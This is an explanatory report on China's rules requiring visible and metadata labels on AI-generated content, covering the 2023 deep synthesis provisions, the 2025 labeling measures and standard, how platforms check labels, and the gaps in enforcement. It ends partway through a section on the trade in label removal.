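# China's 2023 deep synthesis rules and the mandatory labeling of AI-generated content

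## What the 2023 Provisions require

The Provisions on Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services (the 2023 Provisions) are a Chinese regulation on services that make or edit content with AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, released a draft for comment on January 28, 2022 (Rahmat Lim, *China seeks to regulate deep synthesis services and technology*, 2023). It issued the final text jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security on November 25, 2022, and the regulation has been in force since January 10, 2023. Most of its 25 articles deal with matters such as real-name registration, content review and security assessments. Articles 16 to 18 deal with labels, and China's later labeling rules are based on them.

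Article 23 of the CAC's *Provisions on Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022) defines deep synthesis broadly, as the use of deep learning, virtual reality or other generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples include question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, music generation, face swapping, image restoration and 3D reconstruction, so the term covers chatbot replies as well as deepfakes.

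The regulation defines deep synthesis broadly, but narrower concerns prompted it. In a note to the draft, reproduced in Chinese in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), the CAC wrote that criminals were using the technology to spread illegal information, defame people and impersonate others to commit fraud. Face swapping and voice cloning serve all of these purposes. Fabricated news was another concern, and Article 6 bans it even when it is labeled. Such cases continued after 2023. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes fake videos from the National Day holiday of 2024 in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, complained about traffic and swore. The videos drew more than 120 million views. After the Tibet earthquake of January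 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble circulated as real.

### Visible and hidden labels

The 2023 Provisions use one Chinese word, *biaozhi*, for every kind of mark. Chinese regulators have since distinguished explicit from implicit labels in the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the 2025 Measures), in force since September 1, 2025, and these terms make the earlier text easier to follow. In the English text from AGORA, a database of AI laws, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), Article 3 defines an explicit label as one that users can clearly perceive, in words, sound or graphics, either in the content or on the interface around it. An implicit label is one that a service adds to a file's data by technical means and that users do not easily notice.

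An implicit label can be stored in a file's metadata or embedded in the content as a digital watermark. Metadata is descriptive information in the file's header, such as its source, attributes and use. A watermark is a signal that software can detect but people cannot, hidden in the pixels of a picture or the sound of a recording. A screenshot is a new file with a new header, so it loses the original metadata, but a well-made watermark may survive in the pixels.

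### Articles 16, 17 and 18

Article 16 applies to every provider of a deep synthesis service (a generating service, for short). The provider must use technical measures to add a mark to whatever people generate or edit with the service, and the mark must not interfere with their use of it. The provider must also keep logs, as other laws and state rules prescribe. There is no threshold here: a picture of a vase needs the mark as much as a forged speech does. But the article is silent on what the mark should record and on who should be able to read it. It does not even specify that the mark be hidden. The condition about not interfering with use points that way, and the 2025 Measures took it that way, though a small visible logo would arguably have satisfied the wording of 2023. (English readers may see a contrast that is not in the original. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep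 Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a translation by China Law Translate, has "symbols" in Article 16 and "label" in Article 17, where the Chinese has the same word.)

Article 17 is about what the public sees. Where a service might lead the public to confuse or mistake what it is looking at, the provider must put a conspicuous label in a reasonable position on the content. The article lists five classes of service:

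1. dialogue, writing and other services that imitate a natural person in generating or editing text;
2. services that synthesize or imitate voices, or that edit speech so as to significantly change the features that identify a person;
3. services that generate images or video of people, for example by creating, swapping or manipulating faces or by manipulating posture, or that edit them so as to significantly change the features that identify a person;
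4. services that generate or edit immersive, lifelike scenes;
5. other services with the function of generating content or significantly changing it.

A second paragraph requires providers of all other deep synthesis services to offer a function for adding a conspicuous label and to tell users that they may use it, though users do not have to.

Article 18 forbids any organization or individual to use technical means to delete, alter or conceal the marks that Articles 16 and 17 require. It applies to users and third parties as well as companies, whatever their motive. The equivalent clause of the 2025 Measures covers removal only when it is malicious, but it also covers forging labels and supplying others with tools to remove them. Under Article 18, someone who crops a photograph to improve its composition and cuts off a corner label may well be in breach, depending on whether cropping is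 a "technical means", a term the text does not define.

### A face swap and a retouched portrait

Suppose someone uses an app to put a well-known actor's face on a man in a video of a street brawl, then posts it. Article 16 requires the app's operator to add a technical mark and keep logs. Because the app edits faces, Article 14 also requires the operator to prompt the user to inform the actor and get his separate consent. Article 17 explicitly lists face swapping.

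This video therefore needs a conspicuous label, but it is less certain that every face swap does. In the Chinese sentence, the phrase about confusion stands between the words "provides the following deep synthesis services" and the duty to label. The phrase may describe the five classes, in which case every face swap needs a label. Or it may be a further condition, in which case a swap that would fool nobody, such as the actor's face on a dancing teapot, needs none. On the second reading, it is also unclear which rule would cover such a swap, because the optional labeling function is for services outside the first paragraph, and face swapping is inside it.

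Lawyers who advise companies seem to take the safer view. In *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, an overview for clients of the law firm Han Kun, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) treat face swapping and synthetic voices as services that readily cause confusion, and tell providers to mark the output as AI-generated. The third class does not exclude real actors, although AGORA's English version refers to "virtual persons". The word "virtual" was in the Chinese draft but is not in the final Chinese text.

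Softening the light in a portrait and removing a spot from the chin probably counts as deep synthesis if the app uses a trained model, because Article 23 expressly includes image enhancement and restoration. If so, the file needs an Article 16 mark, however trivial the edit. The same edit made with a brightness slider and an ordinary brush probably doesn't count, because the definition requires a generative algorithm.

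Whether it needs a visible label is harder to say. The third class does not apply, because the sitter is still easy to recognize, and on that basis the app would only have to offer a label. But the fifth class depends on the functions a service has, and many photo editors that retouch with AI can also replace a background or generate a whole face. Read literally, the Provisions put such an editor in the fifth class even when the customer has only touched up a chin, and only the confusion test would exempt the picture from a label. Looking at the edit the user actually made is surely more sensible, but the wording does not require it. The Provisions also do not define "significantly", so each company had to decide at what point between removing a spot and reshaping a jaw a label became compulsory.

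### What changed between the draft and the final text

The January 2022 draft was more specific than the final text and, in one respect, much stricter. Article 13 required marks that would let a service recognize and trace its own output after publication. Article 14 required a label near the source note of a text, a spoken notice in audio, and a label in a prominent place in a picture, video or virtual scene, whether or not the content might cause confusion. Under Article 15, a provider that found content without the required label had to stop transmitting it immediately and could resume only once it was labeled.

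The final version dropped all of these requirements. Article 16 no longer mentions tracing, a label in a "reasonable" position is now enough for every medium, and the duty to halt unlabeled content is gone. The final text also replaced the draft's scale of fines with a reference to other laws, and it narrowed the definition of a provider. The draft's definition included organizations that give technical support to a deep synthesis service, so the labeling duties would have applied to them. The final text treats technical supporters separately, and Articles 16 and 17 do not mention them.

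Not all the changes favored industry. The draft had no equivalent of Article 18, which bans removing labels. This may be the more useful provision, since labels do little if anyone can legally remove them.

It is unclear why the CAC dropped the duty to halt unlabeled content, but one plausible reason is that other rules already contained it. The CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2019), in force since January 1, 2020, require services and their users to conspicuously label any inauthentic audio or video that they make or spread with deep learning or similar technology. A service that finds an unlabeled item must stop transmitting it until it is labeled. In a question-and-answer statement (2019) on those rules, the CAC named deepfakes as a technology that was concentrating and amplifying risks. The algorithm recommendation rules, in force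 since March 1, 2022, cover synthetic information of any kind, not just audio and video. Under Article 9 of DigiChina's translation of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a recommendation service that discovers such information unlabeled must label it before passing it on. The 2019 rules have a better claim to being the first to require labels at the point of distribution, though the 2022 rules are sometimes credited with this.

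### From a general duty to exact formats

The 2023 Provisions left two large gaps. They set no format for the wording or size of visible labels or the contents of hidden ones, and they did not require platforms that only host other people's content to label it. Older rules partly covered the second gap, but they applied only once a platform discovered a problem. The 2019 rules required audio and video services to use technology to detect inauthentic material, but those services had no common mark to look for. Two generating services could each comply with Article 16 using marks that no other company could read.

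The later rules on generative AI did little about this. In July 2023, seven government bodies issued interim measures, in force since August 15, for services that generate content for the mainland public. Article 12, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to label images, video and other output in accordance with the 2023 Provisions, but adds no detail. The measures did help by counting a company that offers generation through a programming interface as a provider, which made it harder for a firm supplying a model to other people's apps to claim that it only provided technical support.

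Ten days later, on August 25, 2023, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a practice guide on label formats. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023) describes the three kinds of mark the guide combined. The first was a visible notice. For text, a notice such as "Generated by AI" had to be displayed continuously near the text box or faintly across the background. On pictures and video, the notice was preferably in a corner and had to take up at least 0.3% of the screen or stand at least 20 pixels high. The second was a watermark in images, audio and video, carrying at least the provider's name. To survive some cutting, the whole watermark had to appear in any part of an original picture that covered more than half of it and measured at least 384 by 384 pixels, in any five seconds of video, and in any ten seconds of audio. The third was a metadata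 entry with the provider, the time and a content number.

The practice guide offered far more than the Provisions had, but it was only guidance. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) sets out what providers must assess before they register a service with the authorities. Its single line on labels refers to state rules and national standards, and the practice guide appears only in its list of references. The guide was also written for services that generate content, and under it, providers only needed to be able to extract their own watermarks.

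CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling* reports that the CAC released drafts of two binding texts on September 14, 2024: a set of labeling measures and a mandatory national standard. Comments closed on October 14 for the measures and on November 13 for the standard, according to SESEC's *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*. The drafts covered parties that the 2023 Provisions did not. Norton Rose Fulbright noted duties for app stores, for users who upload AI-generated content, and for the platforms that carry it, which would have to distinguish between confirmed, possible and suspected synthetic content. The standard, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), or GB 45438-2025, came out on February 28, 2025. The final Measures followed on March 7, with the National Radio and Television Administration as a fourth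 issuing body, and both texts took effect on September 1.

The practice guide had called for watermarks in all images, audio and video, but the 2025 Measures only encourage them and require an implicit label in the file metadata. A CAC official, in answers that Geopolitechs reprints, said that watermarks in media files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Metadata labels are cheaper, but a screenshot does not preserve them.

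The 2025 Measures leave the 2023 Provisions in force. The same official described the Measures as refining existing rules, and two of their articles build directly on the Provisions. Article 5 requires services to add metadata "in accordance with" Article 16 of the Provisions, and Article 4 prescribes explicit labels for services covered by the first paragraph of Article 17. Article 4 therefore inherits the uncertainties in Article 17's scope. The official's summary of the duty lists text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes without mentioning confusion, which suggests that the CAC prefers too much labeling to too little. If the app used to retouch the portrait counts as deep synthesis, the file must carry a metadata entry with the name or code of the service that edited it, but whether the picture also needs a visible label still depends on what "significantly" means.

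## How a generating service labels its output

Article 4 of the 2025 Measures gives only rough positions for explicit labels, and Article 5 has only a short list of what the metadata must record. The labeling standard specifies the wording, sizes and data format, and Article 11 of the Measures requires services to follow it.

### Which output needs a visible label

Annex B of the labeling standard lists typical cases for an explicit label. Most repeat the classes in Article 17 of the 2023 Provisions, but the annex adds three that Article 17 does not name: services that generate images from text, services that compose music or other audio, and services that generate video from text or pictures. The annex covers text-to-image generation whatever the picture shows, whereas under Article 17 a service that drew a vase on request could only come under the catch-all class for services that generate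 or significantly change content.

The annex is informative, so it creates no duty of its own, but its opening words suggest that not every face swap needs a label. In Chinese, they appear to cover only those cases within the listed services that may confuse the public. This supports treating confusion as a separate condition, in which case the actor's face on a dancing teapot would need no visible label. Few companies are likely to rely on this reading, because a service that makes millions of pictures a day can hardly judge which ones would fool someone, and labeling them all is cheaper.

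### Wording, place and size

A written or spoken label has two parts. The first is "AI" or the Chinese for artificial intelligence, 人工智能. The second is 生成 (generated), 合成 (synthesized) or both. "AI生成" is therefore enough, but a company logo is not. The standard sets these formats:

| Medium | Form of the label | Place | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The two-part wording, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible font and color, no minimum size |
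| Image | The two-part wording | An edge or corner | Characters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | The two-part wording in speech, or a Morse rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | The two-part wording | An edge or corner of the opening frames; later frames optional | Characters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
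| Virtual scene | The two-part wording | An edge or corner of the opening frame; later display optional | Characters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Interface around the content | The two-part wording | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | On display continuously |

In a video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high, which is 5% of the shortest side. An upright phone video of 1080 by 1920 has the same minimum. Under the 2023 practice guide, 20 pixels would have been enough for either. If a picture is not rectangular, the service measures the shortest side of the rectangle that encloses it.

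The minimum display time is much less demanding. A one-minute video can show its label for only the first two seconds, so trimming the opening or recording the screen from the third second onward produces an unlabeled clip. A label shown throughout would remain in both clips, but the standard leaves that choice to the service.

A service can label audio with a spoken notice or with the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained in a February 2026 article that the rhythm is for recordings that are too short or otherwise unsuitable for a spoken notice. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* translates the article in full. Under the standard, normal Chinese speech is about 120 to 160 characters a minute, so the six characters of 人工智能生成 take between 2.25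 and 3 seconds to say, which is long for a notice on a five-second clip. The rhythm is quicker, but it only works for listeners who know what it means, and probably few do.

Yu gave a similar reason for the corner mark on text, saying that it interrupts reading less than a sentence would. He compared the mark to the "TM" beside a trademark.

Text and audio services can also put the notice on the interface. For example, a chatbot can display one line at the bottom of the window and leave its replies unmarked. But in AGORA's English text, Article 4 requires a service that lets users download, reproduce or export content to make sure the files contain an explicit label. A report exported from the chatbot as a document therefore needs its own notice, such as at the top or the end.

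### What the file records

The implicit label is a single line of text in the file's metadata, in a field whose name must contain "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. Annex E of the standard is binding, unlike Annex B, and sets out seven entries:

- **Label** gives the status of the content: 1 if it is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects that it is. A service labeling its own output writes 1.
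- **ContentProducer** is the name or code of the generating service.
- **ProduceID** is the unique number that the generating service gives to the item.
- **ReservedCode1** is an optional space for the generating service's own security information.
- **ContentPropagator** is the name or code of the sharing platform.
- **PropagateID** is the unique number that the sharing platform gives to the item.
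- **ReservedCode2** is the sharing platform's equivalent of ReservedCode1.

A new picture has not yet reached a sharing platform, so the generating service enters its own name and number in the platform's fields as well. For an imaginary company called ExampleImage, the label on a newly generated image might read:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"ExampleImage","ProduceID":"IMG-20261205-000042","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"ExampleImage","PropagateID":"IMG-20261205-000042","ReservedCode2":""}}
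```

The values should consist mainly of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so a Chinese company would normally enter a code or a romanized name. They include neither the user's name nor the prompt. To find out who made the picture, an investigator would have to give the company the number and ask for its records.

Each file keeps only one such label, so a second AI tool that edits the picture cannot add its own below the first. The standard has no rule on which company's name should remain.

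### What the integrity code can prove

ReservedCode1 is meant to help protect the label and the content against tampering. The standard lets the company choose the method and gives one example, in which a service runs a hash algorithm over the metadata and stores the resulting 40-character string. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing a single letter of the data produces a different hash.

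The standard calls this example a digital signature, but the string has the length of a hash from SHA-1, an old algorithm, and is shorter than the signatures in common use. Anyone can calculate a plain hash, so a forger who changes the producer's name can also replace the hash. A signature requires a private key that only the company holds, and others can check it with a matching public key. A company that copied the example literally might be protected against little more than accidental damage.

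A real signature can prove that the holder of the company's key approved these exact entries, but not necessarily that they belong to this picture. If the code covers only the metadata, as in the example, someone could copy the whole label from a generated image into a genuine photograph of a flood. The signature would still be valid, so the photograph would appear to be certified as AI-generated.

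The company can prevent this by including a fingerprint of the picture in what it signs, but then the check fails if another program recompresses the picture. The company also has to leave the sharing platform's fields out of the signature, because the platform will change them later.

Even a well-designed code is useless once the label is gone, because a file without a label could have come from a camera, a foreign service or a Chinese service whose label somebody removed.

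### Why metadata is compulsory and watermarks are not

Yu's article, in the translation by Geopolitechs, explains further why the CAC left watermarks optional. He wrote that the industry considers watermarks robust, but that they require technical skills many small and medium-sized websites lack. After consultations, the regulators chose explicit labels and metadata, a combination that is moderately difficult to implement.

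Cost also limited the metadata, which records only the most recent platform to carry a file. A list of every platform would make the file easier to trace, Yu wrote, but would add to the cost of transmission, storage and processing.

Another argument for metadata is that anyone can read it. Any website can search a file for a field containing "AIGC", whereas software needs a matching detector to find a watermark, and companies may not want to share theirs. The common format is therefore a simple way to fill a gap left by the 2023 Provisions.

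Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot can strip it, and the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study of how the rules had worked by June 2026, also lists format conversion, re-export from editing software and re-uploading to another platform as causes. People do all of these every day without meaning to deceive anyone. Metadata labels are even harder to keep on text, because a chatbot reply pasted into a post has no file header to carry one.

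The problem also exists outside China. Science and Technology Daily's *Invisible Watermarks Go Live, and AI Writing Begins to Leave Traces* (2026) reports the same criticism of C2PA, an international metadata standard for recording where content came from. Anthropic plans to use C2PA for images and files from its Claude models.

Watermarks survive ordinary handling better, but people can defeat them too. OCPL describes three ways to damage an image's watermark without changing the picture's appearance much: rebuilding the image with another model, making small calculated changes to the pixels, and compressing it heavily. For text, Science and Technology Daily reports that Anthropic is adding a watermark to the output of Claude models released from August 2, 2026. This watermark is a statistical pattern in the words and survives copying and some editing, but Anthropic has acknowledged that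 extensive rewriting, translation or mixing with other text can make it undetectable.

A compulsory watermark would therefore do little against a determined forger. It would mainly help by preserving the label when an honest user takes a screenshot, which is surely a common way for pictures to spread. Yu's argument about small websites is a good reason not to require watermarks of everyone, but a weaker reason to exempt the largest companies. Google's SynthID watermark already covers text, images, audio and video, and China could have required something similar only of services above a certain size. It may still do so, since Yu wrote that work would continue on watermarks and on helping platforms recognize each other's implicit labels.

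### Files without a visible label

Article 9 allows a service to leave out the explicit label if the user asks. A designer may need an unmarked image for a poster, or an editor may want to put one notice on a finished film instead of a mark on every clip. The service must first make the user's labeling duties and responsibility for the content clear in its user agreement, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The implicit label still stays in the file.

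In effect, Article 9 moves the job of warning the public from the company to the customer, who must declare the content as AI-generated when posting it on a sharing platform. If the customer does not, the logs are the safeguard, but they may not last as long as the picture. If someone posts it seven months later, the metadata may still contain the company's name and the item's number, but the company may no longer have the record linking that number to a customer, unless another rule required the company to keep it.

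OCPL found that ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, handled visible labels differently across three of its services. Dramart, a platform for making short AI videos, explained the legal requirements to users and guided them to a "watermark-free" option, a term that in this market usually means free of the visible mark, not of a digital watermark. Dreamina, which generates images and video, put visible marks on free users' output but let paying subscribers get files without them. The overseas version of Seedance 2.0, a video generator, left its output unmarked by default. It does not have to comply with the Chinese rules, but people in China can reach it through a VPN.

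Charging for clean files is not itself a breach, because the Measures do not regulate prices. It is less clear whether buying a subscription counts as a request under Article 9, which does not define the term. A subscriber could easily accept the user agreement without noticing the labeling duties in it. Dramart's explanation seems closer to the purpose of the rule. Dreamina's pricing also gives the company a reason to make the label annoying, since some people will pay to remove it, although OCPL cautions that any estimate of how much companies earn this way is speculative.

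Seedance poses a different problem because a video made abroad can enter the Chinese internet with no visible mark, and Article 9 would not prevent this however it was worded.

### Micro-dramas and digital humans

Two sets of rules from 2026 adapt the visible label to particular kinds of content. The first, the National Radio and Television Administration's *Measures for the Development of Micro-dramas* (2026), took effect on September 1, 2026, and covers serials with episodes of less than 20 minutes. Article 34 requires the producers and broadcasters of an AI-made micro-drama to put a notice in a prominent place in every episode. This closes a gap that Article 9 could otherwise leave, because a studio that obtains clips without visible labels from a generating service must still label the episodes it makes from them.

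The rule affects a lot of content. Beijing Youth Daily's *Micro-dramas Get a Unified "Identity Card"* (2026) reports that Douyin had 221,900 new AI dramas and animated comics in the first half of the year.

The second set, on digital humans, is still a draft, which the CAC published in April 2026 and opened for comment until May 6. A digital human is a virtual figure that imitates a person's appearance and behavior, such as an AI presenter selling kitchen appliances on a livestream. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) reports that providers, users and platforms would have to display a prominent label for as long as the figure appears. This is much stricter than the two seconds required for an ordinary video, but it makes sense for a livestream because viewers can join at any point.

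The CAC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), lists the status after May 6 as "processing consultation". In an August commentary for the business news outlet Yicai (2026), the law professor Chen Bing still described the text as a draft and urged the authorities to put it into effect soon.

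A development zone in Beijing has begun to issue identity certificates to digital humans. Each certificate records the figure's name and facial features and links the figure to the company that runs it. Beijing Daily (2026) reported on December 3 that the zone's approvals were still valid mainly inside the zone, and that officials hoped to use the experience as a basis for regional rules and eventually national guidance.

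## How sharing platforms check labels and pass them on

An AI-generated video may reach a sharing platform with a metadata label, a visible label, both or neither. Article 6 of the 2025 Measures requires platforms such as Douyin and Weibo to look for evidence of AI generation in a fixed order. The strength of the notice they show viewers depends on what they find.

### The order of checks

In AGORA's English text, the procedure runs as follows:

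1. The platform checks the file's metadata for an implicit label. If the label makes clear that the content is AI-generated, the platform puts a conspicuous notice to that effect around the post.
2. If there is no implicit label but the user has declared the content as AI-generated, the notice is that it may be.
3. If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice is that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

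Each notice has a matching value of 1, 2 or 3 in the metadata's Label entry. If the platform finds no sign that the content is AI-generated, it adds neither a notice nor a value.

Suppose a student uses an imaginary service, ExampleVideo, to make a clip of a bridge collapsing in a flood, then posts the original file. Its metadata contains Label 1, so viewers see a notice that the clip is AI-generated, whether or not she declares it.

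A friend posts a screen recording of the clip on another platform. The new file's metadata has no label from ExampleVideo, but he ticks the box for AI content, so the platform adds a notice that the clip may be AI-generated. His sister posts the same recording without ticking the box. The opening frames still show "AI生成" in the corner, and if the platform's software detects this, the platform adds a notice that the clip is suspected of being AI-generated.

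Finally, a stranger posts a recording that starts at the third second, after the visible label has disappeared. If the software detects nothing unusual, the clip appears without a notice, as footage of a real bridge would.

It is odd that the friend's post gets a weaker notice than the student's, even though he admits that the clip is artificial. The rules may give declarations less weight because users can make false ones, but people can forge metadata too. The sister's post is odder still, because viewers see "AI-generated" in the picture and "suspected" beside it. Article 6 also requires the platform to check only whether a label is present, not whether it is authentic, so a genuine photograph with a copied label would get the firmest notice.

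Article 6 does not cover a file that arrives with Label 2 or 3 from an earlier platform. The file has an implicit label, so the steps for files without one do not apply, but the label does not make clear that the content is AI-generated. The natural solution would be for the receiving platform to keep the earlier level.

### What the platform writes into the file

Whenever the platform shows one of the three notices, it must also add to the metadata the content's status, its own name or code, and its own number for the item. In the student's file, it replaces the placeholders that ExampleVideo entered in the platform's fields and keeps ExampleVideo's name and number. The screen recordings have no label to update, so the platform writes a new one. It will rarely know which service made the clip, and Article 6 does not require it to name one. The stranger's file gets no entry, so the next platform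 will find no label in its metadata.

The label names only one sharing platform, to limit costs. Suppose the student's file moves from Weibo to Xiaohongshu to Douyin with its metadata intact. An investigator who gets it from Douyin can ask Douyin who posted it and ExampleVideo who made it. But the file no longer shows that it was on Weibo or Xiaohongshu, even if most people saw it there.

The loss is greater for a screen recording, which has no generating service on record. The first platform's name and number may be the only way to trace whoever first posted the recording, and the next platform overwrites them.

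Tracing may still be faster than it was before the rules. In Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), a research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University described a cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news that took 12 hours to find those responsible, compared with a previous average of 72. This compares a single case with an average, and the article does not explain which metadata entries the investigators used.

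### Why detection is not compulsory

Platforms must check metadata, but Article 6 does not oblige them to search for other traces of AI, only to act on those they detect. The CAC's Yu Yonghe confirmed this reading in the article that Geopolitechs translated. He wrote that the CAC did not make detection mandatory because platforms differ in their ability to recognize AI content. It chose a cheaper combination of users' declarations and platforms' identification of traces.

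The 2025 Measures do not require platforms to actively detect AI content, though some accounts, such as OCPL's, say platforms must. But the 2019 rules on online audio and video still apply where the Measures do not fully cover a situation. Those rules require services to use technology to find inauthentic material, so a video platform that stopped looking for it altogether would be taking a legal risk.

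The technical case for leniency is fairly strong. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images but 55% when AI had altered only part of a real one. In other research, detectors trained on one model's images lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models, and compressing the images reduced accuracy further. Xiaohongshu alone receives more than 9 million posts a day. If nine-tenths of them were made without AI, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those would make about 80,000 mistakes a day.

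No binding rule sets a minimum accuracy for platforms that use detectors. The labeling standard specifies the height of a label's characters but sets no limit on how many unlabeled fakes a platform may miss. OCPL found the official practice guidance on detection non-binding and vague. A platform's effort to find unlabeled content therefore depends largely on its commercial interests. Xiaohongshu promotes itself as a place for contact between real people, so it has reason to pursue automated accounts. A platform that earns money from traffic may be more tolerant of synthetic videos that attract viewers.

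### What users and app stores must do

Article 10 requires users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and to label it with a tool that Article 6 requires the platform to provide. They must do so even if the metadata would have shown that AI generated the content. Article 10 makes no exception for people who repost a clip without realizing that AI made it, though punishing them would seem harsh.

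The same article bars anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and from supplying others with tools or services for doing so. It also forbids harming other people's lawful rights through improper labeling. Someone who put a false AI label on a rival's genuine product photographs would probably breach the article, but it is less clear whether a platform would breach it by mislabeling a painting by mistake.

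App stores are supposed to catch apps that generate unlabeled content before the public can download them. Under Article 7, a store reviewing an app must ask the developer whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check the materials on how it labels content. The article does not require the store to test whether the app actually labels its output, and it does not cover services that people use through a website.

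### A compulsory choice for short videos

A user could neglect all of these duties by ignoring the platform's labeling tool. In March 2026 the CAC announced a program to make that harder for short videos. *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (Yang, 2026) reports that, according to the CAC, inconsistent labels across platforms had let staged marketing, invented stories and AI content mislead the public. Twelve platforms, including Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili, Weibo and Taobao, tested improved labeling functions.

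In May the CAC extended the program to all platforms. Its notice, which appears in machine translation in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has comprehensively deployed to promote the standardization*, required them to offer six standard labels, make users choose one before posting, review new videos, and work through old ones in batches to correct missing or wrong labels. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) lists the labels in English as fictional or dramatized content, AI-generated content, marketing information, reposted content, personal opinions, and "no label required". The last is for records of real life, and viewers do not see it.

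Making users choose a label option helps more with people who forget than with people who lie. Someone who wants to pass off the bridge clip as real can select "no label required" with one tap. But that is a false statement, which may make a penalty easier to justify than if the person had left a box empty.

The categories also overlap. A reposted AI-generated video advertisement fits three of them, but the notice requires the user to pick only one and has no rule on which takes priority. A user who chose "reposted content" could post the video but would not fulfil the duty under Article 10 to declare that it is AI-generated.

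Press accounts of the program include details that are not in the CAC's notice. In *Mandatory Labeling of AI Content Draws a Red Line for Technological Innovation* (2026), a commentary on the state news site China.com.cn, Zhang Xiaowen wrote that the rules took full effect on platforms on June 14 and that an AI label must appear within the first three seconds of a video and measure at least 5% of the picture's width. The notice has no size or timing rule, and the commentary's figures do not match the labeling standard, which requires the label in the opening frames and sizes its characters by the picture's shortest side. The two size rules agree for an upright phone video, because its width is its shortest side, but for a horizontal video of 1920 by 1080 pixels the commentary's rule would require 96 pixels instead of 54.

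Those sizes apply to labels inside the picture. A platform's notice usually appears on the page around the video, where the standard requires the text to stay on display but sets no minimum size. This may explain why viewers can overlook the platforms' labels, which CCTV News, the state broadcaster, described as small white characters.

The timetable also extended beyond a single launch date. AASTOCKS's *CN Cyber Watchdog* quotes a CAC official as expecting the 12 platforms to finish their labeling functions by the end of May and the program to produce notable results before the end of the year.

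### How well it works

Shortly after that deadline, reporters tried to post videos on all 12 platforms. In *Six Kinds of Label, One Must Be Chosen* (2026), CCTV News reported that ten platforms required them to choose one of the six labels. The other two, JD.com and Baidu's publishing service, Baijiahao, let them post with one click. Kuaishou and Weibo had added their own optional labels, such as warnings about dangerous stunts. The reporters did not test whether the platforms noticed when a user chose the wrong label.

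Other evidence suggests that platforms often leave AI-generated content unlabeled. OCPL reports that a researcher from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu in February 2026. In early June, OCPL looked for videos that were clearly AI-generated and still found many without labels on Xiaohongshu and in WeChat's video section. But neither OCPL nor the ChinaTalk researcher gave a sample size or a rate, and browsing misses any AI videos that the viewer mistakes for real ones.

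By Yu's preliminary count, major platforms put notices on more than 220 million items in the first four months under the 2025 Measures. He did not break the figure down by type of notice, so it doesn't show how many notices were based on metadata, which platforms can read automatically, and how many on declarations or detection.

Platforms also mistake human work for AI-generated content. Zhang's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* reports that soon after the Measures took effect, creators complained that platforms had flagged their original paintings, articles and videos as AI-generated, then limited their reach or removed them. In 2026, OCPL found similar complaints from some Weibo and Xiaohongshu users, who said that platforms had flagged posts they wrote themselves by following a popular template. Digital artists have started livestreaming their drawing to prove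 that a person did it.

Platforms must record their suspicion that content is AI-generated in its metadata, so a wrong flag can outlast the post and may follow a downloaded copy to another platform. The Measures contain no appeal procedure and no instructions for removing an incorrect entry. Article 10 prohibits malicious deletion, which presumably would not cover an artist who removed an incorrect entry herself, but she would have to infer that. OCPL also points out that false flags give honest creators a reason to learn how to evade detection, which makes detectors less reliable.

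Western platforms have been tested more systematically. For an audit in 2026, Indicator, a publication on digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labeling 67% of the test posts it received. YouTube labeled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% (15 of 105 images). The results varied with the tool that made the file and the device that uploaded it. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not appear to be adding the industry's standard metadata to the output of its own generator.

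These tests don't show whether Chinese platforms do better or worse than the ones Indicator audited. Indicator knew that every item was AI-generated, so it could calculate the share that was labeled. The researchers in China looked at other people's posts and did no counting, while CCTV's reporters tested a posting form. A fair comparison would require posting the same kinds of files on both sets of platforms, some with metadata and some without, and all without a declaration. It would also need genuine photographs and drawings, because a platform could get a perfect score in an audit like Indicator's by labeling everything.

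### The trade in label removal

Some users pay to have labels removed so that platforms can't find them. In early 2026, Xinhua reporters searched e-commerce and social media sites and found removal services advertised openly. Prices ran from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) for a basic tool to thousands of yuan for custom work.

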